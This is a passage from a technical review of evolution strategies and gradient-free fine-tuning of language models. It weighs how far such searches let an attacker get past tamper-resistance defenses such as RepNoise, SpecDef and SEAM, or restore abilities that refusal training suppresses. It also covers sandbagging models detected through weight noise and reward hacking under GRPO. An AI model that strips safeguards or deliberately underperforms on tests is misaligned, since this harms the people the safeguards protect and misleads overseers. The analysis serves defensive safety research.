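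According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), pairs with equal scores set a minimum population size, because no learning rate helps if every pair ties. Ties also held MeZO back when it maximized accuracy. If a fraction $q$ of pairs tie, the chance that all $N$ pairs tie is $q^N$. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes 29 pairs when 90 percent of pairs tie and 299 when 99 percent do.

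How small $\sigma$ must be for ES to behave like gradient descent depends on model size. A perturbation of $d$ weights has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, as $d$ grows, the average ES update approaches the true gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. If $\sigma$ shrinks at exactly that rate, the update can keep a contribution from third derivatives, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even on some smooth cubic functions. For a model with seven billion weights, the commonly used $\sigma=0.001$ gives a length of about 84. The theorem covers only the limit of large $d$, so it can't be used to determine whether 84 is short or long for a particular model, but experiments suggest that it is long.

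### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Earlier researchers had applied ES to networks with at most a few million weights, usually with 10,000 or more copies per round. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 copies to train all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. Like MeZO, the method stores random seeds instead of perturbations. Each copy always picks its most likely next word, so scores differ only because the weights differ.

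The paper's main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100\times(6+3)+50$. The paper compares ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that sample answers, score them and use backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. All methods evaluated the same total number of training samples. The table gives accuracy in percent, taking the better of two GRPO versions.

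| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

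ES outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods on every model. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all models but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each one. In most cases, ES matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the sample evaluations.

Qiu and colleagues base their claims about stability and reward hacking on a second task, which trained the seven-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. The score depended only on length. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well but didn't answer the question. ES never did this, even though it had no such penalty. Over four runs, the standard deviation of its score was 0.004 or 0.008, depending on the settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues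 suggest that ES is less prone to reward hacking because it rewards regions of weights where most nearby copies score well, which excludes tricks that work only at one exact setting. The explanation is plausible, but one model and one simple task are weak evidence for a general claim.

Later work has not reproduced the size of ES's advantage on Countdown. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with another implementation of GRPO. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4 percent and ES 53.0 percent, so the earlier GRPO result of 14.8 percent was probably far below what the method can do. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points, but on Countdown with the one-billion-weight Llama it reached 37.6 percent and ES only 15.2 percent. By contrast, Hoy, Wang and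 Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that long ES runs beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks with a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

The two methods also differ when a user samples many answers to the same question. When Ba and colleagues matched the amount of computation on a set of hard math problems, GRPO raised average single-answer accuracy from 47.7 to 52.9 percent and ES raised it to 49.9 percent. The chance that at least one of 32 answers was right rose from 77.4 percent to 78.0 with GRPO and 78.9 with ES. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, where ES usually caught up at two answers per question and did better with more. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of answer, and ES seems to do this less.

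### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, for most of a training run, ES improves a model without finding copies that beat it. They trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At first, a sizable share of the 30 copies beat the current model. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, but the model kept improving. The same thing happened with another language model and with a 60,000-weight image classifier that started from random weights.

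A toy model shows how this can happen. Take one weight $a$ that still needs to change and a million weights $b_j$ that already have their best values:

$$L=\tfrac12(a-1)^2+0.0001\sum_{j=1}^{1{,}000{,}000}b_j^2 .$$

At $a=0$ and $b_j=0$, the loss is 0.5. With $\sigma=0.1$, noise in the million weights adds about 1.0 to each copy's loss, and the random change to $a$ typically raises or lowers it by 0.1, so all 30 copies end up near 1.5. But the increase from the million weights varies by only about 0.0014 between copies, so their ranking depends almost entirely on $a$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the weighted average moves $a$ to about 0.05. The noise in the other weights largely averages out and adds only 0.008 to the loss, so the loss falls to 0.46. Moving the same distance along the best copy's perturbation would lower it only to 0.49.

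Dailey and colleagues ran the matching experiments on the real model. Copies that did well at a small $\sigma$ also tended to do well at a large one, even when all the large perturbations did damage. Applying a scaled-down version of the best copy's perturbation made some progress, but the weighted average did clearly better. A smaller $\sigma$ produced copies that beat the current model, but training was much slower because irregularities in the score obscured the differences between copies.

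As with MeZO, nearly all of each step is noise. In their analysis, the useless part of the update is about $\sqrt{d/N}$ times as long as the useful part, where $d$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of copies. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long.

The toy model also shows that ES works well when curvature is spread thinly over many directions, but badly when the same amount is concentrated in one. If a single weight $b$ with the term $100b^2$ replaces the million weights, the average damage is still 1.0, but it now varies by about 1.4 from copy to copy, which obscures the 0.1 that comes from $a$.

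### Low-rank perturbations and larger populations

Scoring a large population is slow if every copy has its own complete set of weights, because the processor spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Sarkar and colleagues address this with EGGROLL, which perturbs each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two thin random matrices, $E=AB^\top/\sqrt r$, where $A$ and $B$ have $r$ columns. For an input $x$, the perturbed layer computes

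$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\,A(B^\top x).$$

All copies share the computationally intensive product $Wx$, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full perturbation has 16.8 million entries, while one with $r=1$ needs only 8,192 numbers. LOZO uses similar low-rank products for two-point fine-tuning, but EGGROLL redraws both factors for every copy. The weighted sum of many such products is no longer low-rank, so the update can still change the matrix in every direction.

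With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-weight models about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES and reached 91 percent of inference speed. Sarkar and colleagues used this speed to train a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per update. The model computes only with integers, so standard backpropagation doesn't apply. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by gradient descent. This shows that ES can train a language model without a usable gradient, but it isn't a clean comparison of optimizers because the two models had different designs.

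A perturbation with $r=1$ looks like a crude substitute for a full one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out what it costs. For an $m\times n$ matrix and a score that is locally a straight line, the expected squared error of the estimate from one mirrored pair is the gradient's squared length times

$$mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}.$$

Full perturbations would give the $mn+1$ part alone. At a width of 4,096, using $r=1$ adds 0.098 percent to it. Thin perturbations therefore save much time and lose almost no accuracy, but they do not reduce the very large error that ES already had.

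Low-rank perturbations can also bias the update. On a quadratic score, the average update equals the gradient for every $r$ and $\sigma$. On other scores it can deviate from the gradient by an amount that grows with $\sigma^2/r$, and Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which rank-one EGGROLL moves away from a local optimum. They found little sign of this bias in language models, where using $r=8$ instead of $r=1$ brought no reliable gain and made each round 12 to 25 percent slower. Perturbation size mattered far more, and quadrupling it cut the average score by 70 to 100 percent in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

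Kaya and Hashemi also replaced the mirrored pairs with single copies, comparing each copy's score with the average of all the others. This version, LOO-ROLL, tests twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations and roughly halves the squared error. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, LOO-ROLL completed 523 updates in about 29 hours, while EGGROLL completed 200. LOO-ROLL reached 52.8 percent accuracy on a set of competition math problems, compared with 44.7 percent for EGGROLL. At an equal number of evaluations, the two versions' results were nearly always too similar to tell apart.

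Larger models seem to lose less from using a small population. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 on GSM8K. With the smaller population, the training score was 3.5 points lower for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.5 points lower for one with 1.5 billion and 0.3 points lower for one with three billion. If larger models needed larger populations, this gap would have grown with model size. The result fits the view that only a few directions in weight space matter much for a pretrained model.

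### What ES does to other abilities

Weight changes that don't help with the target task could still harm the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With ES, nearly all the improvement on Countdown came by round 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10 percent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. The ES model moved roughly a thousand times as far from its original weights as the GRPO model did.

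Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, each update is pure noise, and after $T$ rounds the squared distance should be about

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}.$$

The formula closely matches the distances measured when ES trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, with $\alpha=0.00075$ and 30 copies. It predicts a distance of 86.6 after the first task and 173.2 after the last, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8, so nearly all the movement under ES was unrelated to the tasks.

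The damage was much smaller than one might expect from the distance. After all four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 rounds per task gave the best accuracy when the model trained on a single task, but when it trained on the tasks in sequence, it lost much of what it had learned earlier.

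Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights further causes forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, but mostly kept their scores on tasks outside the training set. They could cancel most of the individual weight changes, starting with the smallest, without losing much of the gain on the target task. They argue that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set, and that one model, one training task and one test can't establish a general loss. On their own seven-billion-weight model, however, average single-answer accuracy over six tasks fell from 60.1 to 59.6 percent, with a small drop even on the task it was trained on with ES.

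On balance, ES does some damage to general ability, especially when training continues long after the target score has stopped rising. *TamperBench* sets a limit of a 10 percent relative loss on a general test. The 4.8 percent drop on MMLU in the four-task experiment would pass, and the HellaSwag result would be borderline. An attacker who stopped early would probably stay within such a limit on an ordinary model, but might not on a model with a defense that ties harmful progress to the loss of general ability.

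### Random guessing near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dropped the updates entirely. They asked how often a single random perturbation improves a pretrained model, and defined the solution density as

$$\delta(m)=\Pr\big[s(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

where $s$ is accuracy on a task and $m$ is a margin. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size, including for margins as large as five points. Small models sat on a local peak where most perturbations hurt, while large ones had many better copies nearby. Gan and Isola call these surroundings a thicket.

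Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks covering math, programming, story writing and chemistry. A copy that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and rankings on different tasks agreed less in larger models.

Their method, RandOpt, uses both findings. It samples $N$ perturbed copies of the model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best $K$, and answers each new question by a vote among them. With up to 5,000 copies sampled and 50 kept, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training compute, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The largest gain was on Countdown, where the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model rose from 10.8 to 63.6 percent.

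Gan and Isola acknowledge that the comparison favors RandOpt in one respect, because it takes a vote among 50 copies of the model, whereas the PPO and GRPO models gave one answer each. RandOpt also doesn't produce a single improved model unless someone trains one on the copies' answers, and until then each question takes 50 times as much compute. On some tasks, the best copy alone did reasonably well. Gan and Isola also found that part of the gain from RandOpt and some rival methods came from putting answers in the right format rather than from better reasoning.

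Luck can affect which copy scores best. If each of the 5,000 copies had an independent 50 percent chance of getting any question right, the best score on 200 questions would still be about 63 percent. The reported gains were measured on new questions, which removes this bias from the final result, but an attacker who wanted a single good copy would need enough test questions to tell better copies from lucky ones.

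A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that thickets arise when pretraining teaches a network several kinds of answer, including the right one. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then looked for random weight perturbations that made it continue a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, 1,000 perturbations produced nothing useful. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some perturbed copies continued the line well. After pretraining on straight lines only, the network was already nearly perfect, so perturbation could add nothing.

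### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues confirmed RandOpt's gains but challenged the explanation for them. They first perturbed progressively smaller parts of the network. On a seven-billion-weight OLMo-3 model, the full method raised Countdown accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Perturbing only one layer recovered much of that gain, and perturbing any single component of the first layer recovered at least 85 percent of it.

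Dufour and colleagues then tested a version that leaves the weights unchanged. Before choosing each word, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and it picks the entry with the highest logit. They gave each "copy" of the model a random list of small numbers to add to the logits. The list stayed the same for every word and every question, so one copy might slightly favor a certain word throughout. They then selected copies and combined their answers by vote, as in RandOpt. The table compares this with the original method and with a simpler one, in which the unchanged model answers each question many times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. All figures are percent accuracy with 50 votes per question.

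| Task | One answer, unchanged model | Perturbed weights, 5,000 copies | Repeated sampling | Biased logits, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench (harder math) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
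| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

Biased logits, using a fifth as many copies, matched or beat perturbed weights on five of the seven tasks. With equal numbers of copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and each won three of the other six. None of the three losses for biased logits was on a reasoning task.

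On this model, most of the improvement seems to come from varied answers and voting. Averaging the copies' weights into one model, instead of having the copies vote, changed accuracy by no more than about three points on any task. Selection matters more when the original model is weak, because most unfiltered answers are wrong and voting can't correct them. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, repeated sampling reached at most 34.3 percent on Countdown, while perturbing the weights and selecting among the copies reached 37.4 percent. On the chemistry task, the scores were 6.9 and 24.9 percent respectively, but the selected copies had mostly learned to name the most common type of reaction. Always giving that answer would have scored 31.9 percent.

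Dufour and colleagues also explain why such different perturbations have similar effects. A small change to the weights shifts the logits approximately in proportion. They calculated this proportional shift and measured how many of a perturbed model's word changes it reproduced. It reproduced 89.7 percent at the usual perturbation size but only 47.2 percent at four times that size, so the approximation misses much of the effect of larger perturbations.

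The reply removes the main evidence that random perturbation finds new experts. If adding fixed random preferences for words to a frozen model gives the same gain, the correct answers were already among those the model was fairly likely to produce. Dufour and colleagues say their reply doesn't rule out thickets. Their largest language model has seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found density still rising at 32 billion.

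RandOpt is less impressive for tampering than its headline results suggest, because voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Harmful requests usually call for long free-form answers, so the attacker is left with individual copies. Dailey and colleagues also found that once training has improved a model on a task, better copies quickly become rare. Repeated guessing therefore soon stops producing improvements, while the weighted average used in ES can continue to produce them.

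### Weight noise and suppressed abilities

Random perturbation is more likely to be useful when a model has an ability but doesn't show it. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes how to check for this by adding random noise to the weights at a range of strengths and seeing whether the score goes up. Noise usually makes an ordinary model worse, so a marked improvement suggests that something was suppressing the model's ability.

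The researchers tested models instructed to do badly and "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Five random perturbations at each strength were enough to consistently find improvements in the models instructed to underperform. With only one perturbation at each strength, the improvement was usually larger than any that noise produced in the honest version of the same model on the same test. This happened in 61 percent of trials for an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the lowest rate, and in 100 percent for a fine-tuned Mistral model. Noise also raised the scores of the locked models, but never when the prompt already included the password.

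With the Llama model, the method missed the sandbagging in nearly four in ten single trials. The researchers found no consistent rule for how strong the noise should be, because the best strength varied between models and tests, and locked models could recover at a different rate from models following an instruction. Someone who doesn't know what score to expect has to try many strengths and may not know when to stop.

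These results are encouraging for an attacker facing a safeguard that suppresses an ability but leaves it in the weights, as refusal training often does. But sandbagging models are an easy case, because only a short instruction or a password separates the weak behavior from the strong one. A developer who trains a model to refuse, and then to keep refusing after fine-tuning, has put much more effort into suppressing the ability.

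Restoring knowledge that a model has actually lost would be harder still. The curve-fitting network without pretraining had no useful copies nearby, and the reply to *Neural Thickets* suggests that even the successes on language models mostly drew on answers that were already likely. By contrast, Sarkar and colleagues used repeated ES updates to train a language model from scratch, but this took far larger populations than the 30 copies that are enough to fine-tune a pretrained model, as well as training data that contained what the model was to learn. The models in the small-population experiments had not lost the relevant knowledge to a safeguard, so those experiments can't show how many copies it would take to restore it.

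## Which obstructions a search by loss values can get around

A search by loss values has a clear advantage over backpropagation when the backward pass gives wrong gradients, but no published weight-level defense seems to rely on making them wrong. On a plateau, the search helps only if there are enough exits nearby. Extreme curvature slows the search about as much as it slows gradient descent. When harmful and benign gradients oppose each other, an attacker who has the gradients can usually get around the obstruction in the same way with less computation. Nobody has measured most of this on safeguarded language models, so the argument relies mainly on calculations with small, made-up loss functions.

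### A wrong backward pass

In the toy model that rounds $c$ to the nearest tenth before multiplying it by ten, backpropagation returns a slope of zero, but the loss still changes in steps that a search can follow. At $c=0$, a perturbation of $0.1z$ makes the model output $k$, the whole number nearest to $z$. The losses of the two mirrored copies differ by $-2k$, so the two-point estimate is $-10kz$. For a standard normal $z$, the average of $kz$ is 1.000 to three decimal places, so the average estimate is $-10$, the same slope the model would have without rounding.

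This works because the perturbation is about as wide as a stair. With $\sigma=0.1$, 38 percent of draws stay on the starting stair and give no information. With $\sigma=0.01$, only about one draw in 1.7 million leaves the starting stair.

Language models can also be trained on scores that stay flat and then jump. When Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to maximize the SQuAD score directly, the model scored 78.5, compared with 84.7 when they used the ordinary loss. On SNLI, accuracy was only 0.3 points lower when MeZO maximized it directly.

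Someone who holds the weights can usually do better by repairing the gradient. Ignoring the rounding on the backward pass also gives $-10$, without noise. Rosati and colleagues considered defenses that make gradients too noisy to estimate and dismissed them as easy to defeat, citing the attacks on image classifiers. Loss values still help find the fault. If backpropagation and a pair of forward passes give different slopes along a random direction, and a smaller perturbation doesn't remove the difference, the backward pass is probably wrong.

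### Plateaus with near and distant exits

Smoothing can turn a plateau into a slope if the perturbations reach the plateau's edge. The one-weight loss $1/(1+e^{20(a-1)})$ drops steeply around $a=1$, but its slope at $a=0$ is about $-4\times10^{-8}$. The calculated slope there after smoothing is still only $-3\times10^{-7}$ with $\sigma=0.1$, but it is $-0.11$ with $\sigma=0.5$, because about one perturbation in 44 then gets past $a=1$.

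*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen et al., 2017) showed the same effect on landscapes with two variables. In one, a strip with a score of zero separated the starting point from a better region. ES with $\sigma=0.18$ crossed the strip, while ES with less noise and ordinary finite differences did not. Finite differences with enough momentum also crossed it, but momentum carried the search into the zero-score area even when there was nothing better beyond. In that case, ES with $\sigma=0.18$ stopped at the edge because none of its samples beyond it scored higher.

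Wide noise did worse on other landscapes. Where the score rose along a narrowing path, ES with $\sigma=0.12$ soon stalled because too many of its samples fell off the sides, while finite differences followed the path to the end. On a ring-shaped landscape, ES with $\sigma=0.16$ settled in the hole in the middle, where the average score of its samples was highest but the score at the center itself was the lowest on the map. An attacker keeps the model at the center of the samples, not the samples themselves, so this kind of search could end with a useless model.

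With billions of weights, a perturbation is much longer than $\sigma$, as *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) points out, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only about $\sigma$. For eight billion weights and $\sigma=0.001$, the length is about 89 and the component about 0.001. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes this as a basic weakness of ES on language models, since a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to any useful direction.

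Suppose the loss is flat until the weights have moved a certain distance along one particular direction, and then drops. With $\sigma=0.001$, the chance that a perturbation gets that far is as follows:

| Distance to the exit | Perturbations that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in $10^{23}$ |

Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO moved a four-billion-weight model a distance of about 1.0 while it learned a task. The search could not reach a lone exit at that distance. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 would let the search reach it, but the perturbation would have a length of about 45,000, and the average damage from curvature, which grows with $\sigma^2$ on a quadratic loss, would be 250,000 times as great.

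A random perturbation is more likely to reach an exit if there are many of them. With a million exits in mutually perpendicular directions, each 0.005 away, a quarter of all perturbations would reach at least one. Gan and Isola describe regions like this, which they call thickets, but they counted improvements around ordinary pretrained models. A defense that flattens the loss might or might not remove the thicket, and this matters more to a gradient-free attacker than the size of the gradient.

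It is tempting to think that gradient-free methods are immune to flatness because they compare points a finite distance apart. Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization*, disproved this for quantum circuits with adjustable settings. On what physicists call a barren plateau, the variance of the slopes, taken over random settings, is at most some $F(n)$ that shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits $n$. Arrasmith and colleagues prove that the difference in cost between a random point and a second point at distance $D$ averages zero and has a variance of at most

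$$m^2D^2F(n),$$

where $m$ is the number of settings. If $F(n)$ halves with each qubit, 20 more qubits shrink this bound on the typical difference about a thousandfold, even for points far apart. When they trained such circuits with three gradient-free optimizers, the number of measurements needed to make progress grew exponentially. *Equivalence of quantum barren plateaus to cost concentration and narrow gorges* (2021) likewise concludes that changing the optimizer doesn't help.

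The theorem covers loss landscapes that are flat almost everywhere, but a safeguarded language model's loss may be flat only near the released weights. Quantum measurements are also noisy, whereas a language model's loss on a fixed batch is nearly exact. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, but it does show that the extent of the plateau matters, and nobody has measured that extent for RepNoise or the other anchoring defenses.

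### When a plateau is only a matter of scale

An attacker hardly needs a search to get past some plateaus. In an October 2026 experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained one layer on top of a frozen language model to sort news stories by topic, and shrank the layer's input by various factors. At full scale, the median run reached the target accuracy after one update. At one-fiftieth, it took 306 updates, and at one-hundredth, none of five runs reached the target within 500. The calculation behind the experiment shows that shrinking the input by a factor of 100 has exactly the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 10,000, so an attacker can undo it by raising the learning rate.

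RepNoise seems to be a less exact case of the same obstruction, since it resisted fine-tuning at a low learning rate but failed quickly at a higher one. Adam also compensates for small gradients by rescaling them.

Dailey and colleagues show that when the score is locally linear and noise-free, the expected movement of evolution strategies (ES) along the gradient equals the step size $\alpha$, however small the gradient $g$ is, because ES divides the scores by their standard deviation. Heavy clipping has a similar effect in the two-point method. Gollapudi and colleagues derive that when every measured slope exceeds the clipping limit, each example counts equally, regardless of the length of its gradient.

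Noise limits how far this helps. If the scores also contain random errors with standard deviation $s$, extending the calculation gives an expected movement of

$$\alpha\,\frac{\sigma\|g\|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2\|g\|^2+s^2}} .$$

When the errors are ten times as large as the real differences, progress falls to about a tenth. Rounding is one source of error. On the one-weight plateau with $\sigma=0.001$, the losses of two mirrored copies differ by at most a few ten-billionths, while 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so the two losses nearly always round to the same number. Backpropagation doesn't subtract two nearly equal losses, so it can compute a slope of $-4\times10^{-8}$ accurately unless some intermediate value rounds to zero or one, as seems to have happened in the overconfident image classifier that Croce and Hein attacked.

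In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, the model multiplies its input by $ab$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The gradient is exactly zero at $a=b=0$, so gradient descent never moves from there. The two-point method doesn't either, because flipping the signs of both perturbations leaves $ab$ unchanged, so both copies in each pair have the same loss. But half of all small random perturbations make $ab>0$ and lower the loss, so an attacker who keeps the best copy escapes at once. Gradient descent also escapes after one random perturbation, which takes much less computation than continuing to search.

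A defender might instead surround the released weights with local minima. In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues reject this idea because bad minima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and because gradient methods with added noise can escape them. Lehman and colleagues found that ES with wide noise ignored a series of small local peaks and reached the best region, while ES with very narrow noise got stuck on the first peak. Both results suggest that small local optima make a weak defense, though, as with exits, wide noise is hard to achieve in billions of dimensions.

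### Extreme curvature

Take a quadratic loss with 1,001 directions. In 1,000 of them the curvature is 1, and in the last it is $10^8$, as it might be after a defense like SpecDef has inflated it. Gradient descent is stable only at step sizes below $2/10^8$, or $2\times10^{-8}$. For the two-point method, Song and colleagues give an exact condition. The largest step size $\eta$ at which the weights stay within a bounded distance of the minimum, on average, solves

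$$\sum_i\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2(1-\eta\lambda_i)}=1,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures and every $\eta\lambda_i$ is below 1. The steep direction contributes almost the whole sum here, so $\eta\times10^8$ must be about two thirds, and the limit is about $6.7\times10^{-9}$. The worst-case limit for a single step is the same.

The next table shows what this means for an attacker who uses half the largest stable step size. The last column gives the number of steps until the remaining distance in an ordinary direction has halved, on average.

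| Curvature | Method | Largest stable step size | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in all directions | Gradient descent | 2 | 1 (reaches the minimum) |
| 1 in all directions | Two-point | 0.002 | 700 |
| $10^8$ in one direction | Gradient descent | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 69 million |
| $10^8$ in one direction | Two-point | $6.7\times10^{-9}$ | 208 million |

The defense shrinks the two-point method's disadvantage to gradient descent in the step-size limit from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of three, but only by making both methods impractically slow. Low effective rank is the usual reason for optimism about zeroth-order fine-tuning, and this loss has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, the lowest possible. But a low effective rank guarantees only that the two-point method is not much slower than gradient descent, so if gradient descent needs millions of steps, the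 two-point method does too.

Adding Adam's rescaling to the two-point method doesn't help much either. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its past gradients, but Malladi and colleagues note that the two-point estimate has the same scale for every weight. More precisely, the average square of the estimate for weight $i$ is $\|g\|^2+2g_i^2$, which is between $\|g\|^2$ and $3\|g\|^2$. If the gradient stays fixed, Adam's divisors therefore differ between weights by at most a factor of $\sqrt3$, far too little to offset a curvature of $10^8$.

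ES with unpaired copies does badly when curvature is concentrated in one direction, and this loss is an extreme case. Moving a copy by $\sigma z$ along the steep direction raises its loss by $\tfrac12\times10^8\sigma^2z^2$. When $\sigma=0.001$, this increase averages 50 across copies, with a standard deviation of about 71. If the other 1,000 weights are each a distance of 1 from their best values, the useful differences in loss between copies are only about 0.03.

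A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the damage, but rounding soon erases most of the changes to the weights. To keep the average rise in the loss at 0.01, $\sigma$ has to be about 0.000014. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight starts at one of these numbers, a change of less than half that spacing is rounded away, so only about one in 60,000 weights of this size would change. The attacker can store the weights in 32 bits instead, but this doubles the memory they need, and saving memory was the method's main attraction. SpecDef models do seem to tolerate little disturbance. Rosati and colleagues tried rounding the weights more coarsely as an attack and found that it immediately destroyed numerical stability.

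Search by loss values can handle one kind of extreme curvature much better than backpropagation, namely fine ripples of limited height. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a shallow bowl covered in ripples:

$$l(x)=0.1\sin(\omega x)+(x/10)^2+0.1 .$$

With $\omega=100$, the ripples have slopes of up to 10, while the bowl's slope at $x=5$ is 0.1, so exact gradients at perturbed points mostly measure the ripples. To estimate the bowl's slope with a standard error of 0.05, using perturbations with $\sigma=0.3$, an attacker would by calculation need about 20,000 of these gradients but only about 25 pairs of loss values.

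Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated robot. The variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the length of the simulation, although the loss averaged over random runs was fairly smooth. In *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023), four evolution strategies (ES) methods all beat four methods based on automatic differentiation at fitting the parameters of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system. Metz and colleagues caution that estimates based on loss values perform poorly as the number of dimensions grows.

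Smoothing the loss by averaging over perturbations multiplies the height of a ripple by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is practically zero in the example, but it only raises a quadratic by a constant and leaves its curvature unchanged. SpecDef enlarges weight matrices, so moving further in a steep direction changes the outputs more and more, which looks more like a steep quadratic than a ripple. However, the loss of a real model isn't quadratic, and no published measurement shows what the smoothed loss of a SpecDef model looks like.

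An attacker who understands the defense may not need a search. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can undo a broad class of defenses that slow training, including their own, with an amount of computation that grows linearly with model size.

### Opposed gradients

Even when a defense like SEAM sets the harmful and benign gradients against each other, a random direction might still improve both goals. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients. A small step lowers a loss if it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with that loss's gradient. In the plane that contains both gradients, the directions that do this for both losses form a wedge with an angle of $\pi-\varphi$. A random step is equally likely to point anywhere in this plane, so the share of steps that improve both is

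$$\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi},$$

whatever the number of weights. The table below also shows how much the best compromise direction lowers each loss, relative to a step of the same length straight down that loss's own gradient. This fraction is $\cos(\varphi/2)$.

| Cosine of the angle | Random directions that improve both | Gain along the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 71% |
| −0.5 | 16.7% | 50% |
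| −0.9 | 7.2% | 22% |
| −0.99 | 2.3% | 7% |
| −1 | None | None |

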